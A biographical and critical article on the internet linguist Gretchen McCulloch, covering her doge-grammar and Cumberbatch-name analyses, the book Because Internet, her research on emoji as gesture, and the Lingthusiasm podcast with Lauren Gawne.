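# Gretchen McCulloch: internet linguist, author of Because Internet and co-host of Lingthusiasm

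## Linguistics degrees, All Things Linguistic and The Toast, up to 2016

Gretchen McCulloch is a Canadian linguist who lives in Montreal and writes about online language for a general audience. She calls herself an "internet linguist". She wrote *Because Internet* (2019), a bestselling book on how people write online, and co-hosts the podcast *Lingthusiasm* with the linguist Lauren Gawne. She has been Resident Linguist at the website The Toast and the technology magazine Wired. In 2021 the Linguistic Society of America gave her its Language, Linguistics, and the Public award.

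Internet linguistics is the study of how people use language online, especially in informal writing, which is unedited everyday writing such as texts, chats and posts. Informal writing is much older than the internet. In an interview with Stevens (2019), *Internet linguistics is becoming its own field of study*, McCulloch listed postcards, diaries, notes and yard-sale signs as earlier kinds, all of which people can write without anyone else's approval. In her account, the internet mostly made informal writing more visible. People used to get their picture of written English from books and newspapers, which were edited. Now they read each other's unedited writing all day and pick up habits from it.

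McCulloch is a descriptive linguist, meaning that she describes how people speak and write without ruling on how they should. Prescriptivists, by contrast, believe that some forms are correct and that everyone should use them. In Queen's Alumni Review's *The language issue* (2019), McCulloch compares her approach to studying birds, since nobody who studies birds complains to one that it is "not tweeting correctly". Montreal Review of Books' *All You Word Are Belong to Us* (2019) calls her a "hardcore descriptivist".

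Descriptive linguists spend most of their time looking for rules, by which they mean patterns that speakers already follow, usually without noticing. They treat a proposed rule as a hypothesis and reject it if people don't follow it.

### From Mi'gmaq verbs to a Tumblr blog

McCulloch earned a BA in linguistics at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario (class of 2011). She finished her master's at McGill University in Montreal at the end of 2013, though *Exploring the way we communicate online* (McCabe, 2019), a profile for McGill's alumni magazine, gives the year as 2014.

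McCulloch's graduate research was on Mi'gmaq, an Eastern Algonquian language, rather than the internet. *Gretchen McCulloch finishes her MA*, a notice in the McGill linguists' newsletter, McLing, gives her thesis title as "Verb Stem Composition in Mi'gmaq". The thesis is about how speakers build verbs out of smaller parts. The list of papers on her website includes two talks on a single verb ending, *-asi*, which she analysed as a marker of the middle voice (very roughly, sentences like "the door opened", which don't name who opened it). In April 2014 she also taught a month-long introduction to linguistics, with a focus on Mi'gmaq, in a joint programme of Cape Breton University and Listuguj First Nation.

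Research on verb stems involves working out which pieces can go together and which cannot. In her best-known article, McCulloch took up the same question about two-word captions on pictures of dogs.

She started the blog All Things Linguistic on Tumblr in May 2012, before she had finished at McGill. It was a daily mixture of explanation, links and jokes. Languagehat, a longer-established language blog, recommended it in a post also titled *All Things Linguistic*, which picked out her posts on the classes of speech sounds, the syllabic scripts of Indigenous languages in Canada, and the phrase "because internet". She also wrote practical posts, including an eight-part guide to drawing syntax trees (branching diagrams of sentence structure), advice for high-school students, and a long series of interviews with people who had studied linguistics and then found work outside academia. By the blog's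 second anniversary, in 2014, she had published more than a thousand posts.

One of her early subjects was "because x", in which "because" comes directly before a noun, without "of", as in "because internet". She had written several posts about it by January 2014, when linguists meeting in Minneapolis voted it Word of the Year for 2013. A blogger who posts every day can cover a construction like this sooner than an academic journal can.

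In *May 2022*, a page of updates marking ten years of blogging, McCulloch (2022) says her articles, book and podcast grew out of the blog. Her first article for The Toast, for example, developed from a blog post.

### Summoning Benedict Cumberbatch

In 2013 Tumblr users had a running joke that however badly you garbled the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch's name, people would still know whom you meant. According to *Benedict Cumberbatch*, an entry in the fan-culture wiki Fanlore, the joke had probably been around since the television series *Sherlock* began in 2010, but it spread only with a second series and a run of popular films. McCulloch wrote a post about what makes an effective synonym for the name. The now-closed site The Toast published the article version, "A Linguist Explains the Rules of Summoning Benedict Cumberbatch", on 2 December 2013.

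"Bandersnatch Cumberbund" works as a variant of Benedict Cumberbatch's name, and so, more surprisingly, does "Wimbledon Tennismatch". McCulloch reasoned that there must be some pattern because fans respond to a good variant with a laugh of recognition rather than a blank stare. She put forward hypotheses, from the general to the specific, and tried to disprove them.

Readers can do some linguistics with no equipment beyond the names she quotes in her opening, by testing possible rules against them. A rule that the first word must begin with B and the second with C fails on "Wimbledon Tennismatch". A rule about rhythm does better, because "Bandicoot Cabbagepatch", "Bombadil Rivendell" and "Wimbledon Tennismatch" all consist of two three-syllable words stressed on the first syllable, like "Benedict Cumberbatch". In poetry, a word with this rhythm is called a dactyl. But "Jonathan Robinson"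 has the same rhythm and doesn't bring Cumberbatch to mind, so the next hypothesis has to account for sounds or silliness as well.

In her popular writing from this period, McCulloch takes a joke people already enjoy, works out the pattern they follow without having been taught it, and gives the term for the concept. Teachers have found proper names useful for similar reasons. Improbable Research's *Rules of Summoning Benedict Cumberbatch* (2025) pairs her Cumberbatch article with a 2018 paper by the linguist Laurel MacKenzie, which describes a course that introduces students to linguistic analysis through the names of people, products and places.

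### The grammar of doge

McCulloch's second article for The Toast, "A Linguist Explains the Grammar of Doge. Wow.", came out on 6 February 2014 and made her well known. Doge was a meme, a joke format that people copy and vary. It had a photograph of a shiba inu, a Japanese breed of dog, with short phrases scattered around it in Comic Sans. Gizmodo's *We Who Spoke LOLcat Now Speak Doge* describes the phrases as thoughts floating in the mind of the dog, or of the person looking at it. Typical ones are "such awake" and "much morning".

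McCulloch argued that doge writers break English in a very particular way, although most people see it as just broken English. *The grammar of doge* (Berson, 2014), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, preserves the core of her description. A minimal doge utterance has at least two, often three, two-word phrases, followed by a single word, most commonly "wow". The first word of each phrase is *so*, *such*, *many*, *much* or *very*.

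Doge writers follow each of the five modifiers with a word it doesn't go with in standard English. "Much" normally goes with nouns for things we don't count, so "much rain" is fine, if a little stiff, but "much birthday" is not. "Many" goes with plurals. "Very" goes with adjectives and adverbs and can't attach directly to a noun. *Meme and Variation*, a column that credits McCulloch's article, explains "much", "very" and "such" using a birthday-themed example, and University of Colorado Boulder (2019) researchers discuss "many".

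| Modifier | Usual partner in standard English | Standard | Doge |
|---|---|---|---|
| much | uncountable noun | much rain | much birthday |
| many | plural countable noun | many things | many sunshine |
| very | adjective or adverb | very bright | very candle |
| so | adjective or adverb | so bright | so language |
| such | "a" plus a singular countable noun, among others | such a treat | such treat |

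Linguists call this kind of limit a selectional restriction, meaning that a word combines only with words of a certain type. English speakers know hundreds of these restrictions but could state hardly any of them. For example, any fluent speaker hears that "many sunshine" is wrong, but few could explain why offhand.

Doge still follows rules, because there are ways to get it wrong. "Very bright, many things, wow" fails because the two pairs are ordinary English. In the comments under Boing Boing's *Linguist explains Doge grammar*, one reader took from McCulloch's article that nearly correct grammar is a faux pas in doge. Scrambling the words at random fails too. "Birthday the much" is far less grammatical than "much birthday", but nobody would take it for doge. To write a good caption, a person has to know which nouns go with "much" in order to pick one that doesn't, and thousands of people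 were doing this correctly without being taught.

"Such" is the awkward case for the rule that *doge* modifiers always mismatch the words they modify. McCulloch called it one of the most versatile of the modifiers, because doge writers put it before nouns ("such wine") as well as adjectives ("such delicious"). "Such delicious" is ungrammatical in standard English, but "such wine" only sounds odd on its own, since "such wine is hard to find" is a normal sentence. The linguist Arnold Zwicky caught this when he shared the article with his readers two days after it appeared, describing the combinations as "either ungrammatical or unusual" (Zwicky 2014). His description is looser than the rule and fits the examples better.

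McCulloch's description is explicit enough for strangers to use. Joel Berson, who wrote the mailing-list post, applied it to the 1942 film *Casablanca*, where an elderly couple practising their English for America say "What watch?", "Ten watch" and "Such much?", and a waiter answers "Hm". Berson declared the exchange "indisputably doge", but it only half qualifies by McCulloch's own list. It has the right shape, with three two-word phrases followed by a single word, but "what" and "ten" are not doge modifiers.

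Glackin (2019), in *So language. Very prescribe. Wow*, a paper with a title in doge, objects on philosophical grounds to the idea that a linguist can describe a language and leave the judging out. The paper argues that people's attitudes about right and wrong usage are everywhere in language, and that there is no principled reason to treat them as something outside it. Doge supports this argument, since the captions are only funny to somebody who feels that they are wrong. The argument is less of a problem for McCulloch's practice, because she can report that English speakers find "much birthday" wrong, and build an analysis on it, without telling anybody to stop writing it.

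The article ended with some history, going back to LOLcats, the pictures of cats with captions in mangled English ("I can haz") that came before doge. *A linguist explains the grammar of doge. Wow* (forza, 2014), on the community site MetaFilter, quotes a passage that presents doge as the next generation of LOLcats. In both, people have the animal talk like an exaggerated version of a human who knows the internet well, but their idea of how such a human sounds had changed by the time of doge.

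McCulloch told Stevens that she was around the second-to-last paragraph of the piece when she realized there was more to the subject. Earlier writers on internet language had mostly dealt with spellings like "gr8", and she thought they had missed the layers of irony that came later. After the article came out, a literary agent emailed to ask whether she had considered writing a book, and more agents followed.

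### Writing full time, 2014 to 2016

The article had nearly 50,000 shares by the end of 2014, and the BBC interviewed her about it. By then popular linguistics was her full-time work, and had been since the end of her master's, according to her review of that year. From spring 2014 to February 2015 she edited Lexicon Valley, the language blog of the online magazine Slate, where she published other people's posts as well as her own. Slate's *Recently by Gretchen McCulloch* lists 38 of her pieces, at least one of them from years later, including posts on why pirates talk the way they do and how poets rhyme in a sign language.

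The next month she began a series of short pieces on internet language for the magazine Mental Floss, each with one observation. In one she divided hashtags into index hashtags, which help people find posts on a topic, and commentary hashtags, which add a remark. In another she asked whether a computer could make a meme.

McCulloch had more room at The Toast, where her column appeared irregularly. Her site lists ten articles for it: one from December 2013, four from 2014, three from 2015 and two from June 2016. Not all of them are about the internet. She wrote about old British accents, the history of gendered pronouns and the syntax of a common swear word. Other articles return to the Cumberbatch formula, such as the 2015 piece on "ship names", the blends that fans make from the names of two characters they would like to see together (John and Sherlock become "Johnlock").

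Two of the 2015 articles were closer to what she did next. One, on sarcasm, begins in what she calls "the sarcasm voice", full of tildes, trademark signs and missing vowels. She then asks why English has no sarcastic counterpart to the question mark, and traces written sarcasm back to the 1500s. In the other, she rereads *Wired Style*, a 1990s handbook of internet usage from the magazine Wired, and explains how she became a descriptivist. She told Stevens that when the handbook came out, internet culture belonged to people who were good with technology, but that two decades later it was youth culture, and a lot of its slang came from young African Americans. She described this borrowing as appropriation and "not necessarily a positive trend".

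McCulloch was already researching her book when she wrote the *Wired Style* piece, and in December 2015 she announced that Riverhead, a Penguin imprint, would publish it. Her last two articles for The Toast appeared in June 2016, just before the site closed. One, written with another linguist, covered the imitation Old English of the novel *The Wake*, and the other covered emoji and what language death really looks like. Readers kept asking for the Cumberbatch and doge pieces afterwards. She eventually put the whole set on her own website as a folder of PDFs, while The Toast's owners decided what to do with theirs (McCulloch, 2018, *February 2018*).

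## Because Internet and the Wired column, 2016 to 2020

Riverhead published *Because Internet: Understanding the New Rules of Language* on 23 July 2019, more than five years after the doge article prompted literary agents to email McCulloch. In the book, she argues that the internet made a vast amount of informal writing visible, and that this writing has rules in the descriptive linguist's sense.

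These rules exist alongside those of edited English. In Language on the Move's *Because Internet* (2024), an interview with the linguist Brynn Quick, McCulloch says that spelling, punctuation and capitalisation in books have changed little. People who find online writing sloppy tend to compare a text message with a book, and she thinks they should compare it with a private letter. Some of the old letters she looked at had emphatic underlining in red crayon. With a pen you can also make a word bigger or doodle in the margin. Early chat programs allowed none of this, and many social media sites still fix the font, size and colour, so people used what they could type instead.

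### How new words travel

Linguists had long wanted a sample of everyday language like this. *Don't Blame the Internet for New Slang*, an excerpt from the book in The Walrus, describes earlier attempts to collect one. In the 1870s, Georg Wenker began mailing forty sentences to German schoolteachers and asking for them in the local dialect. He gave the teachers no training in phonetics, so if one wrote "Affe" (monkey) and another "Afe", nobody could tell whether their villages pronounced it differently. In France, a grocer named Edmond Edmont cycled to 639 villages with a list of 1,500 questions. On Twitter, anyone could search for a word and see how people used it without a linguist prompting them.

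McCulloch uses such material to explain how new words spread through strong and weak ties. A strong tie is someone you spend a lot of time with and who knows many of the same people you do, while a weak tie is an acquaintance who may know none of them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter found that people often get jobs through weak ties, since close friends mostly hear of the same openings. The linguists Lesley and James Milroy used the idea to explain a puzzling sound change in Belfast. Young women in one working-class neighbourhood had begun to say "car" with a vowel closer to the one in "care", although everyone they named as close to them lived in the neighbourhood, where nobody else had the new vowel. The women all worked at the same shop in the city centre and were hearing the vowel from customers.

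Strong ties matter too, because people talk like their friends. Zsuzsanna Fagyal and colleagues tested how strong and weak ties work together by simulating 900 people, each of whom started with one version of a feature (say, "water fountain" or "drinking fountain") and had a chance of copying a contact's version in each of 40,000 rounds. When everyone was closely connected, one version quickly became dominant and stayed dominant. When everyone had only weak ties, all the versions survived and none became dominant. One version caught on for a while and then gave way to another only in a mixed network, with well-connected "leaders" and less connected "loners". They concluded that weak ties bring new forms in and strong ties spread them.

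McCulloch applies the model mainly to Twitter and Facebook. Twitter encouraged people to follow strangers, while Facebook users mostly added people they already knew, and she says this is why Twitter produced more new language. The model predicts that, but Twitter was also much easier to search, so linguists would have noticed its new words sooner in any case.

One study she describes shows how hard it is to tell how much the internet contributes to new slang. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Columbia and Microsoft tracked words that were distinctive of particular American cities on Twitter in 2013 and 2014. For mainly written forms, such as "ctfu" ("cracking the fuck up"), each further exposure doubled a person's chance of using the word. For words also used in speech, such as "hella" and "jawn", the number of exposures on Twitter hardly mattered, presumably because people were also hearing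 them offline. Users were also more likely to pick up a word from someone they shared friends with, which fits the role of strong ties in the simulation.

Because McCulloch thinks about networks, she is wary of explaining language by age or gender alone. In a study of 14,000 Twitter users, men swore more than women overall. But when the researchers grouped people by interest, the mostly male technology group hardly swore, and a woman who tweeted with sports fans wrote like them.

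### Ellipses, full stops and capitals

For the same reason, she sorts internet users into five groups by when and how they came online, rather than by generation. Some used the bulletin boards of the 1980s, before the internet was mainstream. Others came online as it became mainstream, either with their friends or through work, and others joined once everybody was already there. The bulletin board users have been putting tone into typed text for longer than anyone, and in this respect they are more like young people than like many people their own age.

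The best example is the ellipsis. While McCulloch was writing the book, younger people kept asking her why their older relatives put dots everywhere, and whether it meant they were angry. She looked for an explanation in old postcards, which she compares to Instagram posts because they pair a picture with a caption. In a published collection of the Beatles' postcards, George Harrison signs off with lines like "much love... George and Olivia", which McCulloch says looks like a text message from your aunt when typed out.

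Her explanation is that informal writing, like talk, comes in fragments, and writers need a neutral way to separate them. A full stop is supposed to follow a whole sentence and a comma only part of one, but an ellipsis works after either. That makes it safe for people who were taught at school to avoid comma splices (two full sentences joined by a comma), and it takes up little room on a postcard. On a phone, people can start a new line or send a second message without running out of room, so those who learned informal writing on screens separate their thoughts that way. When they see an ellipsis, they look for another reason for it, such as a pause or something left unsaid.

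This explains the misunderstanding well, since it requires only that two groups have different default separators. Her account of how the older habit arose is shakier. The older people she asked mostly told her that the dots were "correct", and the part about sentences and clauses is her best guess. The other three Beatles, who were about Harrison's age and writing the same sort of card, punctuated in fairly standard ways, though McCulloch does say that only some older people use the dots this way.

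The ellipsis is one example of typographical tone of voice, McCulloch's term for using capitals, punctuation, spelling and spacing to show how a written line should sound. "Thank you" sent as a message by itself sounds polite and cheerful with an exclamation mark, but with a full stop, many younger readers hear a falling pitch and wonder what they have done wrong. The end of the message already marks the end of the sentence, so the full stop adds only the fall in pitch. In a longer message, full stops are needed to separate the sentences, so readers don't mind them.

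Capitals acquired a tone in a similar way. Some early computers had only capitals, because memory was expensive, so capitals couldn't convey a particular tone. Once people could choose between upper and lower case, they began using capitals for shouting. McCulloch remembers that about twenty years before the interview, office workers wondered how to tell a boss that his emails looked as if he was yelling. She thinks even most older people now know that capitals look like shouting.

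Some of the older people she heard from believed that writing can't convey tone of voice and that nobody should read tone into their punctuation. The younger ones were sure they conveyed it in writing all the time. She doesn't say which group punctuates correctly, but she agrees with the younger people that writing can convey tone, and adds that people misread each other face to face as well.

### Emoji as gesture

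McCulloch's research on emoji began with data from SwiftKey, which made a predictive keyboard app for phones. She announced the work in *August 2015* (2015). According to Austin Chronicle's *Our Emoji Habits* (2016), the company's co-founder Ben Medlock had approached her with an offer to look at its records of emoji use. She and Medlock presented the results on 12 March 2016 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. The festival's listing, SXSW's *The Linguistic Secrets Found in Billions of Emoji* (2016), raised the possibility that emoji were a shift away from word-based language. McCulloch put the audience at 275 in *March 2016* (2016).

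The figures suggested that emoji were not replacing writing. Only 4.6% of keyboard sessions included emoji, and about one in a thousand included a run of five or more with no words. "Most people aren't writing out emoji stories," McCulloch told the paper before the talk. In *Why emoji are a truly unique form of expression*, Larson reports from the talk that 70% of the emoji people sent were positive, and that the most common combinations were repetitive, often the same emoji repeated.

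McCulloch had already told the Austin Chronicle that emoji make writing more like speech because they give a sense of what your hands are doing. But she hadn't connected this with the academic study of gesture, which neither of her degrees had covered. In 2017 she was stuck on the emoji chapter, and Lauren Gawne, a gesture specialist and by then her podcast co-host, offered to read the draft. McCulloch (2026) recalls that Gawne responded, "You realize this is all related to gesture, right?" in *April, May, & June 2026*, a page that also collects her older updates. McCulloch asked for a short introduction to the field but got a list of chapters from several academic books. Gawne eventually sent her own teaching slides and answered questions, and McCulloch rewrote the whole chapter.

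The two then went back to the SwiftKey data, which *Emoji Grammar as Beat Gestures* (McCulloch and Gawne, 2018) describes as over a billion emoji from people who had set their keyboards to US English and opted in to sharing data. To protect privacy, nobody looked at individual messages. The paper says the data was collected from January to April 2016, which can't be quite right for data presented on 12 March, unless SwiftKey added to it later.

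They reasoned that if emoji are a language, they should have a grammar, and sequences of emoji should look something like sequences of words. They compared the 200 most common sequences of two, three and four emoji with the equivalent lists of word sequences from a corpus of about 500 million words of American English. A single emoji repeated made up 53% of the pairs, 52% of the threes and 39.5% of the fours, while none of the word sequences were a single word repeated. Even "very", which English speakers can repeat, appeared as "very very" or longer in only 442 of 585,083 cases. Emoji users also didn't care much about order, and sent many common sequences in either order, whereas "birthday happy" is wrong in English.

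McCulloch and Gawne proposed that repeated emoji are like beat gestures, the rhythmic hand movements people make as they speak, such as thumping a podium. Graham (2020), summarizing the chapter for a linguistics blog, gives the example of clapping between words for emphasis, a common beat gesture among African American women, which people write with a clap emoji after every word.

In a second joint paper, *Emoji as Digital Gestures*, Gawne and McCulloch extend the comparison to other kinds of gesture. They start from how researchers classify gestures, by how fixed their meaning is and how much they depend on the accompanying speech, and argue that emoji have the same range of functions. Gawne explained the types to general readers in Quartz's *The unique way emoji improve how humans communicate*, and most of the emoji examples below are hers.

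| Type of gesture | In conversation | In a message |
|---|---|---|
| Emblem (has a meaning by itself) | a thumbs up | the thumbs-up emoji |
| Illustrative | hands held apart to show the size of a fish | cake, balloon and gift after a birthday wish |
| Metaphoric | hands held apart for a "big idea" | the "top" arrow for something good |
| Beat | thumping a podium | a repeated clap |
| Pointing | a finger pointed at a cake | an emoji pointing to a link |
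| Illocutionary (shows the intention behind the words) | a wink | a laughing face |

McCulloch (2018) demonstrates the last type in *Emoji are Gesture*, her slides for an emoji conference. She sets the words "Good job" beside a smile, an eye roll, a thumbs up, a wink, a kiss and a middle finger in turn. The reader takes the same words as praise, sarcasm or an insult, depending on the picture.

An independent test supports the negative part of the comparison, that emoji have no grammar of their own. *The grammar of emoji* (2019) reports an experiment in which sixteen people at Tilburg University chatted in pairs, using only emoji and punctuation in some rounds. Participants mostly sent one emoji at a time, repeated one, or listed related ones, and showed little consistency in word order.

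Showing that emoji work like gestures is harder than showing that they lack grammar, because something can lack grammar without being a gesture. Doodles in the margins of old letters, for example, also accompany words and follow no syntax. McCulloch and Gawne could count repetition in emoji and in English, but there was no large public corpus of gestures, so for gestures they relied on how researchers define a beat.

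Emoji also differ from gestures in some plain ways. A speaker can gesture while talking, but a writer has to type an emoji before or after the words. Gawne grants this, and also that hands can make any shape, while emoji users had 2,823 symbols to pick from when she wrote. A less obvious difference comes from an earlier experiment that *The grammar of emoji* took as its model. When English speakers had to communicate with their hands alone, they settled on a regular order of doer, thing acted on, then action ("girl, pizza, eat"). The people limited to emoji in Tilburg didn't do this. The tasks differed, since the gesturers were describing set scenes and the emoji users were chatting freely, but emoji may resemble gestures mainly when they appear with words. In the SwiftKey data, 85% of the sessions with emoji also had words.

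McCulloch and Gawne say they would change their minds about emoji becoming a language if a large study like theirs found that emoji had the structural regularities of one. McCulloch was listed to give a talk on emoji myths at a linguistics conference in Germany in August 2026, ten years after Austin.

### The Wired column

McCulloch became Resident Linguist at Wired while *Because Internet* was in preparation. McCulloch (2018) announced the first column in *October 2018*, and the series ran until at least June 2020, when she wrote about Covid-19 and translation. Her list of columns also includes pieces on children's use of emoji, predictive text, how fans organize an online archive, and "boomerspeak", the parody of older people's online style. It also includes an extract about capital letters from the book.

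The first column was about "Voldemorting", which means deliberately avoiding a name, as characters in the Harry Potter books do with the villain Voldemort. *45, a.k.a. Cheeto, a.k.a. the Manchurian Combover* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion of the column, gives one definition as never speaking the name of "someone truly terrible". Online, the practice also has a practical purpose. Writing "birdsite" for Twitter or "the Cheeto" for Donald Trump keeps a post out of searches for the real name and avoids giving either one extra attention. As in the Cumberbatch game, people have to understand the substitute, but it also has to be useless to a search engine.

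In the spring of 2019 McCulloch wrote the Wired column "Coding is for everyone — as long as you speak English", and she quotes its central passage in *April 2019* (McCulloch, 2019). A computer doesn't need its commands to be English words, because another program, the compiler, translates them into ones and zeros anyway. A potato emoji would work just as well as IF. Commands look like words because people remember words more easily than arbitrary symbols, but that only helps people who know the words. A beginner who speaks no English has to learn "if", and every other command, much as an English speaker would have to learn the potato. McCulloch thus goes beyond internet slang to ask which languages the technology suits, as she does in another Wired piece, on why some mid-sized languages, like Swedish, have far more online resources than others with as many speakers.

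### Reception

*Because Internet* was a New York Times bestseller, and TIME, Amazon and the Washington Post each named it a best book of 2019. McCulloch (2020), in *June 2020*, counted more than 200 pieces of media coverage in 2019. McCulloch (2019), in *May 2019*, quotes the starred review in Publishers Weekly, which called the book "funny and fascinating", though an author's website is likely to favor good reviews. The book has been translated into Japanese, Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The Spanish translation came out in 2025 as *Arroba Lengua*. "Arroba" is the Spanish word for the @ sign.

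Books like this one also face an older objection, that the internet is ruining young people's English. McCulloch's reply draws on Crispin Thurlow's research into the scare over texting acronyms, in which journalists mixed a few real ones, such as BTW, with fanciful ones that nobody used. McCulloch read articles like these at the time and wondered if she wasn't cool enough to know what the acronyms stood for. She saw the same thing happen with emoji, and points out that after more than ten years of them "the kids are still using words also". This is a good answer to the prediction that pictures would replace words, but it doesn't settle whether texting habits get into school essays.

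McCulloch told Quick she wished she had read Walter Ong's *Orality and Literacy* (1982) before writing *Because Internet*. Ong's book deals with how societies without writing hand down what they know. McCulloch and Gawne covered the subject in a podcast episode instead.

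## Lingthusiasm and linguistics for the public, 2016 to 2026

McCulloch and Gawne started the podcast *Lingthusiasm* while McCulloch was still writing *Because Internet*. Gawne, who is Australian, was then a postdoctoral researcher at SOAS in London and had written the linguistics blog Superlinguo since 2011. She now teaches at La Trobe University in Australia. They began production in mid-2016 and launched with three episodes that December, though they celebrate the anniversary in November. The first episode was about why a single world language wouldn't bring world peace, and the second was about pronouns. When there were six episodes, a post titled "Lingthusiasm" on the well-known linguistics blog Language Log recommended all of them.

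The hosts opened 2025 with their 100th episode, a list of a hundred facts about linguistics. *July, August, & September 2026* (McCulloch, 2026) lists episode 120, an interview about how languages die, among that summer's episodes. That number matches three episodes at the launch plus one every month since. During those years, McCulloch had book deadlines, and Gawne moved between countries and had children.

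A typical episode is a lightly edited conversation of 35 to 45 minutes. The hosts want it to sound like linguists chatting in a conference corridor, but be easy for outsiders to follow. Some episodes are interviews, and at least two are bilingual videos, including one from 2023 in English and Auslan, Australia's main sign language. Sarah Dopierala, who has a background in linguistics, joined in 2018 to make the transcripts. These are free, and McCulloch has warned listeners not to pay podcast apps for AI versions.

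In 2024, The New York Times included Lingthusiasm in a list of five podcasts for "word nerds". The entry, which McCulloch quotes in *October, November, & December 2024*, describes the show as "often as much about social habits as it is about language" and gives the example of an episode on conversations in which one person talks too much or too little.

### Who pays for it

*Lingthusiasm* has no advertising. Advertisers pay per thousand listeners, which doesn't suit a show with a small, specialised audience. Universities and grant-makers weren't realistic funders either, since the hosts live in different countries and McCulloch doesn't work at a university. In March 2017 the hosts began asking listeners to pay through Patreon, a site where people support creators with small monthly payments.

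The main tier cost $5 a month and included bonus episodes, which were 10 to 12 minutes long at first and full length from December 2017. The show started to become financially sustainable about a year after its launch, with around 300 patrons. If each had paid $5, that would have been $1,500 a month before fees, for two hosts and a producer. Most of the money goes to the production team. Some evens out McCulloch's freelance income, and according to a *Lingthusiasm* post about the show's 2025, she is grateful that patrons keep her afloat while she works on projects that don't earn anything yet.

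Patrons can now choose from more than 110 bonus episodes. *Lingthusiasm* advertises one on poetry, which covers how haiku are adapted to English and how poets in American Sign Language repeat handshapes. Bonus episodes take a lot of work and reach perhaps three percent of listeners, so the hosts make some of them chattier, which requires less research. The hosts use the free episodes for anything a teacher might want.

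Some ideas didn't work. The third bonus was a typed chat instead of a recording. It saved hardly any effort, patrons didn't like it, and people still ask where bonus three is. The hosts also once offered to give a talk to anyone who paid $500 a month. Nobody signed up, and they eventually withdrew the offer out of concern that someone might.

Patronage also exposes the show to things the hosts can't control. Patreon took 5% of earnings when they joined and now takes 8 to 12%. The number of patrons grew well in 2020 and 2021, when people were at home, but barely grew in 2022 and 2023.

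### How the hosts explain things

In 2023 Gawne and McCulloch published "Communicating about linguistics using lingcomm-driven evidence", an article about their methods, in the journal Language and Linguistics Compass. Lingcomm is short for linguistics communication, the practice of explaining linguistics to people outside the field. The word dates from 2017 and was modelled on "scicomm", for science communication. The abstract, which McCulloch reproduces in *April, May, & June 2024*, lists four methods: framing a topic, introducing terms, using metaphor, and using humour and awe.

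Framing starts with choosing a small enough topic. A textbook usually introduces adjectives along with all the other parts of speech, but McCulloch and Gawne gave them a whole episode, and did the same for the "r" sounds, so listeners don't have to learn a set of related terms to follow one idea. The hosts also word their questions to avoid assuming what a listener knows or will answer. Their framing reflects the descriptive linguist's attitude that any way of speaking is worth being curious about. One of their slogans, which they sell on mugs and shirts, is "Etymology isn't Destiny", meaning that a word's history doesn't determine how people may use it now.

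The hosts use technical terms sparingly. The title of a 2023 episode, "Look, it's deixis, an episode about pointing!", includes a rough definition of the term. Deixis covers words such as "here" and "tomorrow", whose meaning depends on where and when somebody says them. In the episode, they discuss how pointing differs between societies and why people disagree about which Tuesday is "next Tuesday". They also say "International Phonetic Alphabet" in full, although linguists call it the IPA, because outsiders find the full name easier to understand and remember.

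McCulloch and Gawne can sometimes use a technical term without the listener having to learn it, which they call "jargon for free". Their best example is a tweet by the astrophysicist Katie Mack, who put "cosmic microwave background" between two plainer sentences that said much the same thing. Readers know all three words, so they can read past the term without stopping. McCulloch and Gawne also cite research on science teaching which found that students remember a concept better when they meet it before its technical name. This is decent support for the method, though a student in a class has more reason to concentrate than someone listening to a podcast while doing housework.

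They sometimes use a metaphor that is already in the terminology. "The verbs had been being helped by auxiliaries" is an episode on what schoolteachers call helping verbs, and its title contains three of them: "had", "been" and "being". McCulloch came up with a stranger metaphor for the vocal tract, the "meat clarinet". A clarinettist's breath vibrates a reed and the tube shapes the sound, much as a speaker's breath vibrates the vocal folds and the throat and mouth shape the sound. The comparison is imperfect because a clarinet's tube is rigid, whereas a speaker changes the shape of the vocal tract to make different vowels, largely by moving the tongue.

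Jokes can teach linguistics too. After an episode on real and silly linguistics holidays, the show asked listeners to celebrate World Schwa Day on 2 July, the middle day of the year, by taking up "a medium posture" and saying "uhhh". Schwa is the vowel at the start of "about", and speakers make it with the tongue in the middle of the mouth, so anyone who gets the joke has learned how to produce the sound. An example of awe comes from the pointing episode, which includes the fact that dogs can understand a pointing finger but wolves can't.

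McCulloch and Gawne later tried to turn some of this into a theory. Linguists routinely ask speakers whether a sentence sounds grammatical, and the two proposed asking people in the same way whether a passage makes them curious. They compared a thread of tweets by Mack with a Wikipedia article on the speed of light and the abstract of one of Mack's research papers. The Wikipedia article gives the time sunlight takes to reach Earth, 8 minutes and 17 seconds on average. Mack tells readers that they are seeing the sun as it was about eight minutes ago, which makes the same fact about something they have seen for themselves.

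The comparison makes the idea clear but can't show which features matter, because the three texts differ in vocabulary, structure and framing. McCulloch and Gawne also chose the texts and did most of the judging. As a next step, they suggest changing one feature at a time to see how audiences react.

### The listener survey

The Compass article also draws on a 2022 survey of *Lingthusiasm* listeners, presented in the abstract as evidence of how the audience responds to these choices. The survey included some small language experiments. One was the bouba/kiki test, in which people decide which of two shapes, one rounded and one spiky, is "bouba" and which is "kiki". Most people, in many languages, call the spiky one "kiki". The test has become an internet meme, so the hosts wanted to know whether seeing the meme had changed people's answers. They also asked about synesthesia (seeing letters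 in colour, for example) and whether the plural of "emoji" is "emoji" or "emojis". They discussed the results in a bonus episode in May 2023.

The respondents were listeners who chose to take part, and the show has recruited for later surveys in the same way. In its 2024 invitation, *Lingthusiasm* promised questions about who the listeners were and "some fun linguistics experiments". Anyone who had found the show too technical or too silly had probably stopped listening before the survey came out. The hosts can therefore learn from the survey what their regular audience enjoys, but not whether the four methods work on people who don't already like linguistics. To find that out, they would need to play different versions of an explanation to people who had never heard the show.

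### Videos, emoji and an award

McCulloch has reached a much broader audience through video. She and Gawne wrote the scripts for Crash Course Linguistics, a series of 16 videos, each about ten minutes long, for the educational YouTube channel Crash Course. They worked with the production company Complexly and the linguist Jessi Grieser, who checked the facts. Most of the work took place in 2020, and the last three videos came out in 2021. In 2024 the team published a case study on how they made the series inclusive. McCulloch (2026) reports in *2025 year in review* that the first video had passed a million views. The first video in a series tends to get the most views, so that figure doesn't measure how many people watched all 16.

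She has also co-written scripts with Tom Scott, a British maker of educational videos. One is about "there'dn't've", a contraction of "there would not have" that some English speakers say but hardly anyone writes, and another is about machine translation. Another is about whether the language you speak changes how you think, and the answer in its title is "No. Mostly." McCulloch returned to this subject with Gawne in a 2025 podcast episode on the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that a person's language shapes or limits their thinking.

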